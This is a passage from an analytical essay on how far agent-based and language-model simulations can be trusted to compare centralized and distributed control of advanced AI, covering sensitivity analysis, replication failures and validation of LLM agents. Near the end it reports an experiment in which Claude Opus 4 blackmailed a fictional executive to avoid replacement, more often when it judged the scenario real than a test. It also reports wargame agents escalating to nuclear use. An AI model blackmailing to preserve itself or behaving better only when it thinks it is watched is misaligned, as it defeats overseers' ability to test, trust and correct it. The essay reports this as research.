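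Field studies showed that these experiments left out two important features of real resources, which grow back over time and vary from place to place. Marco Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues added both in a 2010 study, where people moved around a virtual landscape and harvested tokens that could regrow. Fines did not increase the total harvest unless participants could also communicate. Earlier experiments had often found that fines alone raised total earnings, so making the experiment more realistic changed the result. Janssen and others also built agent-based models of these experiments and checked them against several patterns in the data at once.

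Matching several patterns is a much harder test than matching an average. In *Empirical agent based models of cooperation in public goods games*, Wunder, Suri and Watts used data from over 150 people who played almost 100 games about contributing to a common fund. A model with three parameters predicted average contributions extremely well but their distribution extremely poorly. An average of 50% could mean everyone gives half, or half the players give everything and the rest give nothing. In the example of nine AI holders, a disaster depends on how many are reckless, so a model that correctly predicted only their average behavior could badly misjudge the risk.

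Researchers also compared local and central control in the field. Ostrom and colleagues collected data on more than 200 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by a government agency. Wai Fung Lam found that the farmers' systems performed better even after he adjusted for differences in the environment, which he needed to do because farmers may have kept control mainly where irrigation was easier.

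A model of irrigation in Bali is one of the best examples of a simulation tied closely to a real institution. Stephen Lansing and James Kremer (1993) simulated 172 farmers' associations along two rivers. When neighboring associations plant rice together, their fields are also empty together, which starves pests, but they all need water at the same time. Harvests in the model were best when groups of associations coordinated on about the same scale as the island's traditional water temples, and worse when each association had its own schedule or all of them shared one.

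When simulated associations copied their most successful neighbors, similar groups formed without anyone planning them. Lansing and Kremer also compared the model's harvests with real ones. The model helped explain, after the fact, why pests and water shortages had followed a government campaign in the 1970s that encouraged farmers to plant as often as possible.

Local control is not always better. Decentralization had very mixed results in Bolivia, even though two United Nations organizations had called it a success. In one case, municipal officials with close ties to the tourism industry forgot or ignored farmers' demands. Ostrom warned against treating any single form of government as right for every shared resource.

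### From farmers and firms to AI developers

To test whether one of these results carries over to AI agents, He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's experiment with groups of 16 language-model agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In 480 games, 7,677 of the agents' 7,680 first choices were the exact center of the map, and the network had no significant effect on their earnings.

The researchers then added one sentence telling agents to make their first choice at random. Faster networks now did better, as they had with people, and each extra step between agents reduced average earnings by 1.37 points. But the added sentence raised earnings by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. An effect found in people can therefore also occur in AI agents but be smaller than the effect of a small change in their instructions.

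More capable agents may also need a different structure. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) reports simulations in which the best network depended on how well agents could search. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups that include both people and AI, favors moderately sparse networks, because agents with too few connections can't pool their knowledge and those with too many spread errors. Designers of an AI project can use such findings to organize its staff and agents, but the support for moderately sparse networks doesn't establish how many competing projects there should be.

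Ostrom's findings are more useful for agreements between developers. They suggest that a few developers could restrain themselves without merging if they talk regularly, can check on each other and help write the rules. But AI developers can hide dangerous experiments, while irrigation farmers can usually see when a neighbor takes too much water. The farmers also suffer from shortages themselves, whereas much of the harm from AI could fall on people who have no say in the agreement. Ostrom's communities also had generations to correct their mistakes.

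In the models of governments and firms, central decision-makers can overlook a good solution, but they are trying to find one for the whole organization. These search landscapes therefore leave out the main worry about a single AI project, which is that its leaders would use it for themselves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did include selfish leaders in their game with language-model agents, but nobody has tested that model against real institutions as thoroughly as researchers have tested models of shared resources.

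## How easily do the results change when the assumptions change?

Small changes to an agent-based model, even ones the modeler thought too minor to mention, can reverse its results. Robert Axelrod's 1986 simulation of social norms produces the opposite result if it runs longer. In another well-known model, cooperation vanishes when "less than or equal to" becomes "less than" in a single rule.

A modeler can change a model's parameter values, its structural assumptions or the details of its implementation. In the nine-holder example, doubling each holder's chance of being reckless changes a parameter, while having the holders share one system changes the structure. Critics of Zollman's model of scientists tried both kinds of change. Implementation details are the other choices a programmer must make before the model will run, such as the order in which agents act or how ties are resolved.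 Published papers often omit some of these choices.

### Changing one input at a time

Modelers often test a model by changing one input at a time. They start from a baseline, raise or lower one input, record the result, and return to the baseline before changing the next.

A made-up example shows what this can miss. Suppose the risk of disaster with several AI projects depends on how hard they race and how well they can contain each other's failures. A single project has no rivals, so neither factor affects its risk.

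| Pressure to race | Containment | Risk with several projects | Risk with one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong | 5% | 20% |
| High | Strong | 10% | 20% |
| Low | Weak | 10% | 20% |
| High | Weak | 45% | 20% |

A modeler who starts from the first row and changes one input at a time will test only the first three rows, and several projects will look safer than one in all of them. With both changes, the risk from several projects is 45%, which makes one project safer. Each change alone adds 5 percentage points, so adding the separate effects would predict a risk of only 15%. Inputs interact when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects.

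Testing inputs one at a time covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Ten inputs that can each be low or high have 1,024 combinations, and one-at-a-time testing covers 11 of them. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, show the same problem geometrically for inputs that can take any value in a range. If the possible combinations form a cube, the tested points all lie within a ball that just touches its sides. The ball fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% of the equivalent space with ten.

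Changing one input at a time is an adequate test for a linear model, where an input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that about a third used this method, although only 7% of the models were clearly linear. Modelers like it because any change in the result must come from the input they changed, and because it avoids extreme combinations of inputs that can make a model crash. Varying all the inputs together can also produce an embarrassingly wide range of results, such as a policy that might bring either large gains or large losses.

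### Measuring how much each input matters

A better method is to vary all the inputs together over many runs and calculate how much of the variation in the results comes from each one. A common measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input *X*ᵢ and a result *Y*, it is

*S*ᵢ = Var[E(*Y* | *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the index for an input *X*ᵢ, the modeler holds *X*ᵢ at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of *X*ᵢ. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of the result.

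If the four rows of the table are equally likely, the risk with several projects averages 17.5%, with a variance of 256.25 squared percentage points. The risk averages 7.5% when the pressure to race is low and 27.5% when it is high. The variance of those two averages is 100, so the index for racing is 100/256.25, or 0.39. The index for containment is also 0.39, and the remaining 0.22 comes from the interaction between the two.

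A second measure, the total-effect index, includes an input's interactions as well as its separate effect. *SSRCA* (2025), a paper on sensitivity analysis for agent-based models, compares a new method with it. In the example, the index is 0.61 for each input.

Neither index shows which arrangement is safer. In this example, several projects are slightly safer than one on average (a risk of 17.5% against 20%), but the ranking reverses in one case out of four, and by a wide margin. An input that raises the risk of both arrangements equally can have a high index without affecting the ranking. Modelers comparing two arrangements should therefore analyze the difference in risk between them and report how often it changes sign.

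### An epidemic model with 940 parameters

CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, helped move the British government toward suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020. It simulates individuals who can infect each other at home, school, university and work. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) measured how uncertainty about the model's parameters affected its predictions of deaths.

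The model had 940 parameters, many of which played no part in simulating COVID-19. With advice from its developers, Edeling and colleagues varied 60 of them at some stage and kept 19 for the final analysis. Testing three values of each of the 19 in every combination would take more than a billion runs. They used a method that concentrates on the most influential parameters, so they needed only 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

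The three most influential parameters were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before suspected cases isolated. Their separate effects accounted for about 50% of the variance in deaths in one scenario and 67% in the other. Interactions among all 19 parameters accounted for only about 10% to 20%.

Edeling and colleagues found that the model's predictions were more uncertain than its inputs. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio averaged about 20% for the inputs, but 61% for predicted deaths in the first scenario and 39% in the second, so the model roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first and doubled it in the second. In the second scenario, a run with the standard settings reached 50,000 deaths after roughly 600 days, while runs with other plausible settings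 reached that number in less than 200 days.

Even these wide ranges did not cover the actual number of deaths well, partly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Edeling and colleagues varied the model's parameters but not its structure. They also point out that the Imperial team never claimed its settings would match later death counts. The team's main message was that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

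A model of AI control might have far fewer parameters, but modelers would know less about each of them than doctors knew about COVID-19.

### Longer runs and other rules

Independent AI developers who agreed on safety rules would have to decide who takes on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Axelrod's model of norms simulates this problem with 20 agents. When an agent cheats, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent who sees the cheating can punish it, in which case the cheater loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After every four rounds, the program copies the more successful agents, with occasional random mutations. Because punishers lose points, agents tend to stop punishing, and cheating spreads.

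Axelrod then let agents punish anyone who saw cheating and failed to punish it. He ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and a norm against cheating took hold every time.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations they got the same result as Axelrod, but in the long run the norm usually collapsed. When almost nobody cheats, agents rarely have to punish anyone, so their willingness to punish can drift down without immediate harm until it is low enough that agents benefit from cheating again.

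Galan and Izquierdo also changed other parts of the model:

- Cutting the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1% made the norm collapse much sooner.
- Axelrod's payoffs were extreme, because an agent could gain at most 3 points by cheating in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the penalty for failing to punish and the cost of imposing it by ten, the norm collapsed quickly.
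- They tried three other rules for copying successful agents, and the results varied substantially. Under one of them, in which random pairs compete to be copied, the norm almost always collapsed in the long run.
- Raising the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10 made the norm survive in almost every run. Agents cheated a little more often, which gave others more chances to catch those who failed to punish.

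All four copying rules fit the same verbal theory, that successful behavior spreads. Han and colleagues' model of the AI race relies on a similar theory, so its thresholds could also depend on which copying rule developers follow. Varying only the numbers in a model would not reveal this. *Sensitivity analysis*, a management paper, found that the most important influence on the results of one well-known agent-based model was not a numerical parameter.

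Galan and Izquierdo do not blame Axelrod for relying on five short runs, since their analysis needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1986. A lack of computing power no longer justifies relying on so few short runs.

### Details of the code

*Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) tested whether two separately written programs would produce the same results if they followed the same rule. The first was Axelrod's model of culture, in which villages on a grid copy traits from their neighbors. Villages are more likely to copy neighbors that resemble them and never copy those with which they have nothing in common, so distinct cultural regions can survive. The second was Sugarscape, a much larger model by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, which the team altered to use Axelrod's rule.

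Axelrod's program and Sugarscape gave statistically indistinguishable results in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was a grid of 400 villages, where Axelrod's program ended with an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. The researchers traced this to the order in which villages acted. Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time, so one village could act several times before another acted at all. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list, which gave every village one turn per round. The researchers had known about this difference but judged it too small to matter. After they removed it, the programs' results matched in all 12 comparisons.

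Changing the model's structure had a much larger effect. When Axtell and colleagues let agents move around the map, the average number of cultures fell from about 21 to 1.1, because any agent could eventually meet any other.

Two models can agree by producing identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions, or the same relationships between results. Even before the correction, both programs reproduced Axelrod's most surprising finding, that a grid of 400 villages ends up with fewer regions than a grid of 100. Two models of AI control would agree well enough if they ranked the arrangements in the same order. But Axtell and colleagues warn that models can also appear to agree because the modelers did too few runs to detect a difference.

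In *Replication, Replication and Replication* (2003), Edmonds and Hales found a more serious problem in a model that Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Axelrod published in *Nature* in 2001. Each of the model's 100 agents has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. An agent helps another if their tags differ by no more than the helper's tolerance. The helper loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1 point, and agents with higher scores leave more copies of themselves. The model appeared to show that cooperation can develop among agents that help others similar to themselves, even if nobody returns favors.

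Edmonds and Hales wrote two independent versions of the model, whose results matched each other but not the original's. When each agent had two chances to help per generation, agents helped 42.6% of the time in the new versions, compared with 4.3% in the original. The published description did not specify how to handle ties when the program compared two agents and copied the one with the higher score. The new versions broke ties at random. When Edmonds and Hales instead favored the agent whose turn it was, the rate fell to 4.4%. With three or more chances to help, the tie-breaking rule made almost no difference.

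They then required the difference between tags to be strictly less than the tolerance, and helping fell to zero at every setting they tried. The original rule makes an agent with zero tolerance help any agent with exactly the same tag, while the stricter rule stops it from helping at all. Slightly altering the tags each time the program copied an agent also cut helping from about 74% to 4% when agents had three chances to help. The cooperation had come from exact copies that the rule forced to help each other, which is a much narrower result than the published one.

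### What newer tools can fix

Slow models have often made a full sensitivity analysis impractical, according to *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025). A modeler can instead run the model at a limited number of settings, train a fast machine-learned surrogate to predict the results, and use those predictions in place of most further runs. The surrogate can miss a sudden change between the settings in its training data, so the modeler still has to check important predictions against the original model.

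Bayesian calibration helps with uncertain parameters. It resembles indirect calibration, but the modeler gives less weight to combinations of values that fit known data poorly instead of discarding them, then compares the control arrangements across all the combinations. Edeling and colleagues suggest building a surrogate model for CovidSim's most influential parameters, which would make this kind of calibration computationally feasible.

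Both tools search within the structure that the modeler has chosen. If a model of AI control has no rule that lets staff refuse an order, changing the parameters will not add one. Modelers can build several structures and weight the results, but someone has to think of each structure first.

With one common sensitivity method, a model's random variation can look like an effect of its inputs. Most methods also assume that every input can vary independently. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) explains that farming decisions break this assumption because some are optional. For example, the dose of fertilizer matters only if the farmer uses any. A comparison of one AI project with several has the same problem, since the pressure to race domestic rivals exists only if there are domestic rivals.

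### Tests for a comparison of AI arrangements

A ranking of one AI project against several should pass the following tests before anyone relies on it. It could pass them all and still be wrong, because every version of the model might leave out the same thing.

1. The modeler has done enough runs. If the true risks of disaster were 2% and 3%, five runs of each arrangement would have a 78% chance of showing no disasters at all. It would take about 2,000 runs of each before the gap was twice its standard error.
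2. The ranking survives longer runs, or the modeler has a good reason to care only about the short term.
3. It survives when all the disputed parameters vary together. The modeler should choose their ranges before seeing the results, and then report how often the ranking reverses and by how much.
4. It survives other structures that informed critics consider reasonable, including different rules for how developers respond to each other. The race models do not pass this test yet, as the disagreement between Polborn's two models shows.
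5. It does not depend on who moves first, how the program breaks ties, or whether a threshold includes its exact value.
6. It disappears when the modeler switches off the mechanism that supposedly causes it. Edmonds and Hales set every agent's tolerance to zero in their version of the tag model, and with three chances to help, agents still helped 75% of the time. Tolerance therefore could not explain the cooperation.
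7. Another team can reproduce the ranking from the written description alone. Aligning Sugarscape with Axelrod's model took about 60 hours of work, excluding the time spent writing it up, which is a small price for a check on a decision of this size.

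## Do language-model agents remove the old problems?

Language-model agents save modelers from writing a rule for every decision, but they make a simulation harder to check. In recent tests, they have been poor substitutes for specific individuals and for teams role-playing governments. They provide better evidence when they are the AI systems someone would deploy, although that evidence mostly concerns today's systems.

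Critics have long complained that agents with handwritten rules are too simple to represent people. A language model can take a plain-English description of a situation, reason about it, negotiate with other agents and explain its choice. Modelers usually give each agent a persona, a memory of earlier events and a way to plan.

Interest grew quickly after 2023, when researchers filled a small simulated town with language-model agents. That same year, WarAgent used language models to simulate the two world wars, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). An early wargame study then put five models in charge of nations and found all five prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). By March 31, 2026, a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" returned 4,200 results for that year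 alone. Validation standards can't keep up with that pace, according to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026).

### How researchers check these simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to represent human behavior. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main form of validation. Typically, someone judged whether the agents were believable or whether the results resembled a familiar social pattern. In some studies, another language model judged this. About half of the studies included an objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based models.

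Believability is a weak test because developers train language models to produce humanlike text. A simulated director of an AI company could write a convincing memo about safety and still delay dangerous releases far more often than real directors do. Even studies that used real data often checked the wrong thing. Several simulations of social media compared the style of the agents' posts with that of real posts, although the modelers wanted to know how users react to one another. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which researchers show that individual agents work well and then treat the whole simulation as validated.

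Language-model agents make some old problems worse. A modeler can read a handwritten rule and switch it off to see what changes, but nobody can fully explain why a language model with billions of parameters made a particular choice. The same prompt can also produce different choices on different runs.

Sensitivity analysis has also become more expensive. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of 100 agents that each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a language model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, would cost $5,000 or $100,000. The paper gives the larger figure as half a million dollars because of an arithmetic error. Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run.

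A second review is more encouraging. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 studies that were highly cited or came from leading AI conferences. Twenty had done some sensitivity analysis, nine of them only in part. The two reviews covered different studies and applied different standards. In an earlier version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg wrote that no existing study had done the sensitivity analysis it needed.

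### The case for the method

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can solve the main problems, including too little variety, a tendency to please the user, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. It recommends giving models much more information about each person and training them on social science data.

They also cite two impressive results. In one project, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments on Americans, after an adjustment for measurement error. In another, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each transcript. The agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

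Anthis and colleagues consider the method ready for pilot studies and exploration, where a false alarm does little harm. Larooij and Törnberg also see a use for it in developing early theories. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) describe both their worries about using language models in social simulation and the potential for using them productively. Wenyue Hua, a coauthor of that paper, also led the work on WarAgent.

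Anthis and colleagues mostly cite successes from studies in which people answered questions alone. A comparison of one AI project with several depends on how actors respond to each other over many rounds, so an early error can affect every later move.

### Comparisons with people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

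The table shows two measures of success. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
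| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's 75% accuracy is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers score. Adding the hundreds of extra answers to the demographic facts did not significantly improve accuracy. It did help the model tell people apart, but the correlation was still weak. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version got the correlation above 0.23.

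The twins were somewhat better at estimating averages. Their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. Their answers also showed more trust in technology than the participants' answers did. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and showed less concern about targeted advertising. A modeler using such agents to simulate the public's reaction to a powerful AI project could easily underestimate the opposition.

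Models can also reason differently from people in games. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player who picks exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 extra points. If the opponent is likely to pick 20, the best choice is 19. But an opponent who reasons the same way will also pick 19, which makes 18 better, and so on. The median human choice was 17, while the language models nearly always chose 19 or 20. AI developers face a similar problem when they guess how much safety testing a rival will skip, so a simulated race could turn out differently from a real one if the agents think fewer steps ahead than people do.

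*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of language models with people in wargames. Six models received the same briefings and options as groups of American students who had played governments, companies or aid organizations in four simulated crises. Depending on the model, they chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

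Each decision had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would agree with the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Agreement in the second round was no better than that. Part of the fall in agreement came from a change in the scenarios, since the wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round. Agreement was lowest in a dispute over the Arctic. Two groups of students would not always agree with each other, so 100% agreement is not a realistic expectation. But even perfect agreement would only show that the models could imitate students, who may not behave like real officials.

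An earlier wargame about the United States and China did use national-security experts. It found that models can respond more aggressively than the experts, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

### Too little variety

Language models tend to produce typical answers and leave out unusual ones. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Wu and colleagues found that 14 of the 21 studies they reviewed compared agents with human data or earlier findings, but only nine of those looked at variety. Most of the nine found less variety among the agents.

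This can change which arrangement looks safer. In the nine-holder example, a single holder was safer than nine when two reckless holders among the nine were enough to cause a disaster (a risk of 10% against 22.5%). Suppose the holders are leaders whose appetite for risk follows a bell curve, and the top 10% are reckless. If simulated leaders have the same average but half the spread, only 0.5% of them are reckless, and the risk is 0.5% with one leader and 0.09% with nine. The simulation would wrongly rank nine leaders as safer than one, even though it got the average leader right.

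A modeler could avoid this by setting each leader's willingness to take risks with a rule based on real data, and using a language model only for tasks such as negotiation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that some researchers advocate similar hybrids. The modeler would still have to check that the agents' choices reflected the differences in their instructions.

### Sensitivity to wording and to the choice of model

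In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The instructions described each agent as strategic and told it to maximize its payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when this description was a paragraph, but only 23.0% of the time when it was a bulleted list with the same meaning.

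Across three formats, cooperation changed by as much as 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 75 for GPT-5.2, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek. Testing agents separately would not have revealed the full effect. Against simple programmed opponents, switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points. Interaction between agents also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini but reduced it for DeepSeek.

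A modeler therefore can't assume that a badly chosen format will affect one AI project and several competing ones equally, because the competing projects interact more. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues argue that policy claims need the most thorough checks of this kind.

The choice of model can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of the games, and only three of the models ever produced that outcome. A researcher who had used one of the other five might have concluded that a peaceful acquisition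 was impossible.

Studies of cooperation also contradict each other. Wu and colleagues cite one in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than people, and another in which language models never cooperated again after a single betrayal. Differences in the games, prompts and models could all have contributed to the conflicting results.

### Remembering the answer

Modelers often test a simulation by checking whether it reproduces the past, but this works badly with language models because their training data describe the past in detail. WarAgent's developers compared the alliances and declarations of war in their simulations with the historical record. A model could match that record by recalling what happened in 1914, even if it were bad at predicting what governments would do in a new crisis. Hiding the countries' names does not solve the problem because, as Wu and colleagues point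 out, models can often recognize a situation without them.

Peng and colleagues found signs of the same problem in psychology. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected. The digital twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one designed to test it.

Training data also include many scientific papers on AI races. If simulated developers cut corners when a rival catches up, they may be repeating a published argument, in which case the result is not independent evidence for it. A fair test of a simulated government needs a crisis that began after the model's training data ended, which rules out the world wars and leaves few cases.

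### Stand-ins and samples

Language-model agents can stand in for people, like the dummy in a crash test, or be samples of the AI under study, like the car. Engineers have to check that the dummy moves and breaks as a human body would, but the car needs no such comparison because it is one of the cars the company sells.

In Chupilkin's war game, the agents stood in for governments, so their behavior is informative only if governments behave similarly. In the clinic experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, the agents were the kind of software a clinic might use, so how they handled appointments is direct evidence about such software, even if a human receptionist would have handled them differently.

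The distortions described above also mean something different when the agents are samples. Too little variety among nine agents is an error if they represent nine presidents, but if they represent nine companies' AI systems, it may be an accurate warning that the systems will all make the same mistake, as happened in the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. These systems are also sensitive to wording in real use, so researchers should test many versions of the instructions that developers and customers would write.

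Most simulations of AI control would need some agents that represent AI systems and others that represent people. The AI systems might do the research and monitor each other, while people decide whether to merge two projects or seize one. The leaders in the game by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could represent either. If they represent AI systems told to maximize their own payoff, the exploitation is a sample of how such systems behave. But if they represent company directors or heads of government, it is little evidence of how those people would act until someone compares it with the behavior of real leaders.

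### How far a sample can be trusted

A sample of today's AI systems is useful for a long-term decision only if later systems behave similarly. Developers replace their models within months. In 2026, some researchers were still publishing results for GPT-5.2 while others were already using GPT-6 models. Wu and colleagues note that Llama 3 was much more exploitative than Llama 2, which was forgiving. Two models of the same generation can also differ, as GPT-6 Luna and Sol did when given the same decisions.

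Running one model a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that model but does not show how its successor would behave. Keeping the simulated environment fixed and repeating the experiment with each major new model would be more useful. If one arrangement did better with several generations of models from different companies, it would be more likely to do better with the next one. This would still be weak evidence about systems far more capable than any yet tested, the systems that make the choice between centralized and distributed control so important.

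AI systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, though less reliably than people could. In an Anthropic experiment from the same year, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive at a fictional company to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. The researchers did not control what the model concluded, so something else may have caused part of the difference.

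Many of the experiments on control are openly games with points, so the agents can tell that nothing real is at stake. If this makes them behave better than they otherwise would, the results will make whichever arrangement depends more on AI systems restraining themselves look better than it is. It could instead make them more ruthless, since exploiting another player in a game harms nobody.

Researchers can reduce this problem by observing AI agents in ordinary use. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* gives the example of Moltbook, a social network of language-model agents. But researchers who only observe such a network can't put half of its agents under a single authority and compare them with the rest.

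## Is comparing two policies easier than forecasting, and how should the results be used?

Comparing two policies in a simulation can be easier than forecasting the result of either, because errors that affect both forecasts equally cancel out. But centralized and distributed control of AI differ in the mechanisms that modelers know least about, so fewer errors cancel than in most comparisons. Simulations are more useful for finding out when each arrangement fails.

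### Errors that cancel

The best defense of policy simulations is that they can compare two policies correctly even when their forecasts are wrong, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy still shows whether someone has lost weight. For example, a mistake about how fast AI will advance may affect centralized and distributed control equally.

Let A and B be a model's forecasts of the risk of disaster under two arrangements. The uncertainty in the difference between them is

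Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, which measures how widely a forecast's errors spread. Cov is the covariance, which is large when the two forecasts tend to be too high or too low together.

Suppose that each forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points, and that the true risks are 5 points apart. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of ranking the arrangements wrongly depends on how closely the errors are correlated:

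| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the difference | Chance of a wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.2 points | 6% |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 31% |
| 0 | 14 points | 36% |
| −0.5 | 17 points | 39% |

When both forecasts are equally uncertain, the difference is more certain than either of them only if the correlation is above 0.5.

Modelers can create some of this correlation by using the same random draws for the same events in both simulations. Many programs take all their draws from a single stream, so if one simulation makes an extra draw, all its later draws are used for different events than in the other. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, solved this for disease models by matching the draw for each agent's every decision at each time step.

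Matching can save a lot of computing. In the earlier example with true risks of 2% and 3%, about 400 matched pairs could replace the 2,000 unmatched runs of each arrangement. This assumes that every run that ends in disaster under the safer arrangement also does so under the riskier one.

Matching helps less as a policy's effects spread. Klein and colleagues simulated how continuing a male circumcision program for five more years would affect HIV infections. Matching cut the number of runs needed to estimate averted infections by a factor of 24 over five years, but only by a factor of 1.4 over 50 years, because by then the program had affected most of the simulated population. A choice about who controls advanced AI could affect nearly everyone much sooner.

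Matched runs also show how much a policy's effect varies. In *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry*, a moderately effective package of distancing measures prevented an average of 10.4 symptomatic infections, but as many as 45 in one pair of runs. If merging AI projects lowered the risk of disaster by one percentage point, it might have prevented a disaster in 1% of runs and caused none, or prevented a disaster in 16% of runs and caused one in another 15%. The average effect is the same, but in the second case a small error about either effect could reverse the ranking of the two policies.

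### Errors that do not cancel

Using the same random draws for both options removes noise but doesn't correct wrong assumptions. Errors from those assumptions cancel only if they affect both options equally, and many of the disputed assumptions about AI control apply mainly to one. For example, racing between domestic rivals mainly affects the distributed arrangement, while abuse of power by a project's leaders mainly affects the centralized one. Misjudging either would bias the comparison.

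An error about a risk that both arrangements share can still reverse their ranking. Suppose that each AI project has a 1% chance of losing control of its system, and that a single project also brings a 10% risk of dictatorship. Adding the two risks gives about 11% for one project, while five independent projects have a total risk of about 5%. A modeler who mistakenly sets the chance of losing control at 5% will get about 15% for one project and 23% for five. The ranking reverses because the error applies to every project, so it raises the total risk much more when there are five.

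Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using agent-based simulation to inform policy*, doubt that most agent-based models can predict the effects of policies well enough to choose between them, mainly because the models contain many unreliable assumptions and leaving out one important mechanism can change the result completely. The Nasdaq simulation, for example, got the direction of the change in spreads wrong.

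A model that follows real events closely can still be wrong about what would have happened under different conditions. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematical systems in which tiny differences grow quickly. Even when the form of the equations was known, slight errors in the parameters or noise in the data could ruin these counterfactual predictions. Estimates of what actually happened could remain accurate because new observations kept correcting them, but there are no observations of a history that did not occur to correct the counterfactual predictions.

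This is most damaging to claims about a particular course of events, such as the claim that a merger in 2028 would have prevented a certain accident. Averages over many runs can be stable even when no single run is predictable, if the model's rules are right.

### What pandemic modelers tested

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub produced one of the largest sets of conditional projections that researchers have scored against real events. From February 2021 to November 2022, it published 14 rounds of projections of weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths, up to a year ahead. In each round, four to nine teams used different models to project the same four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less contagious variant.

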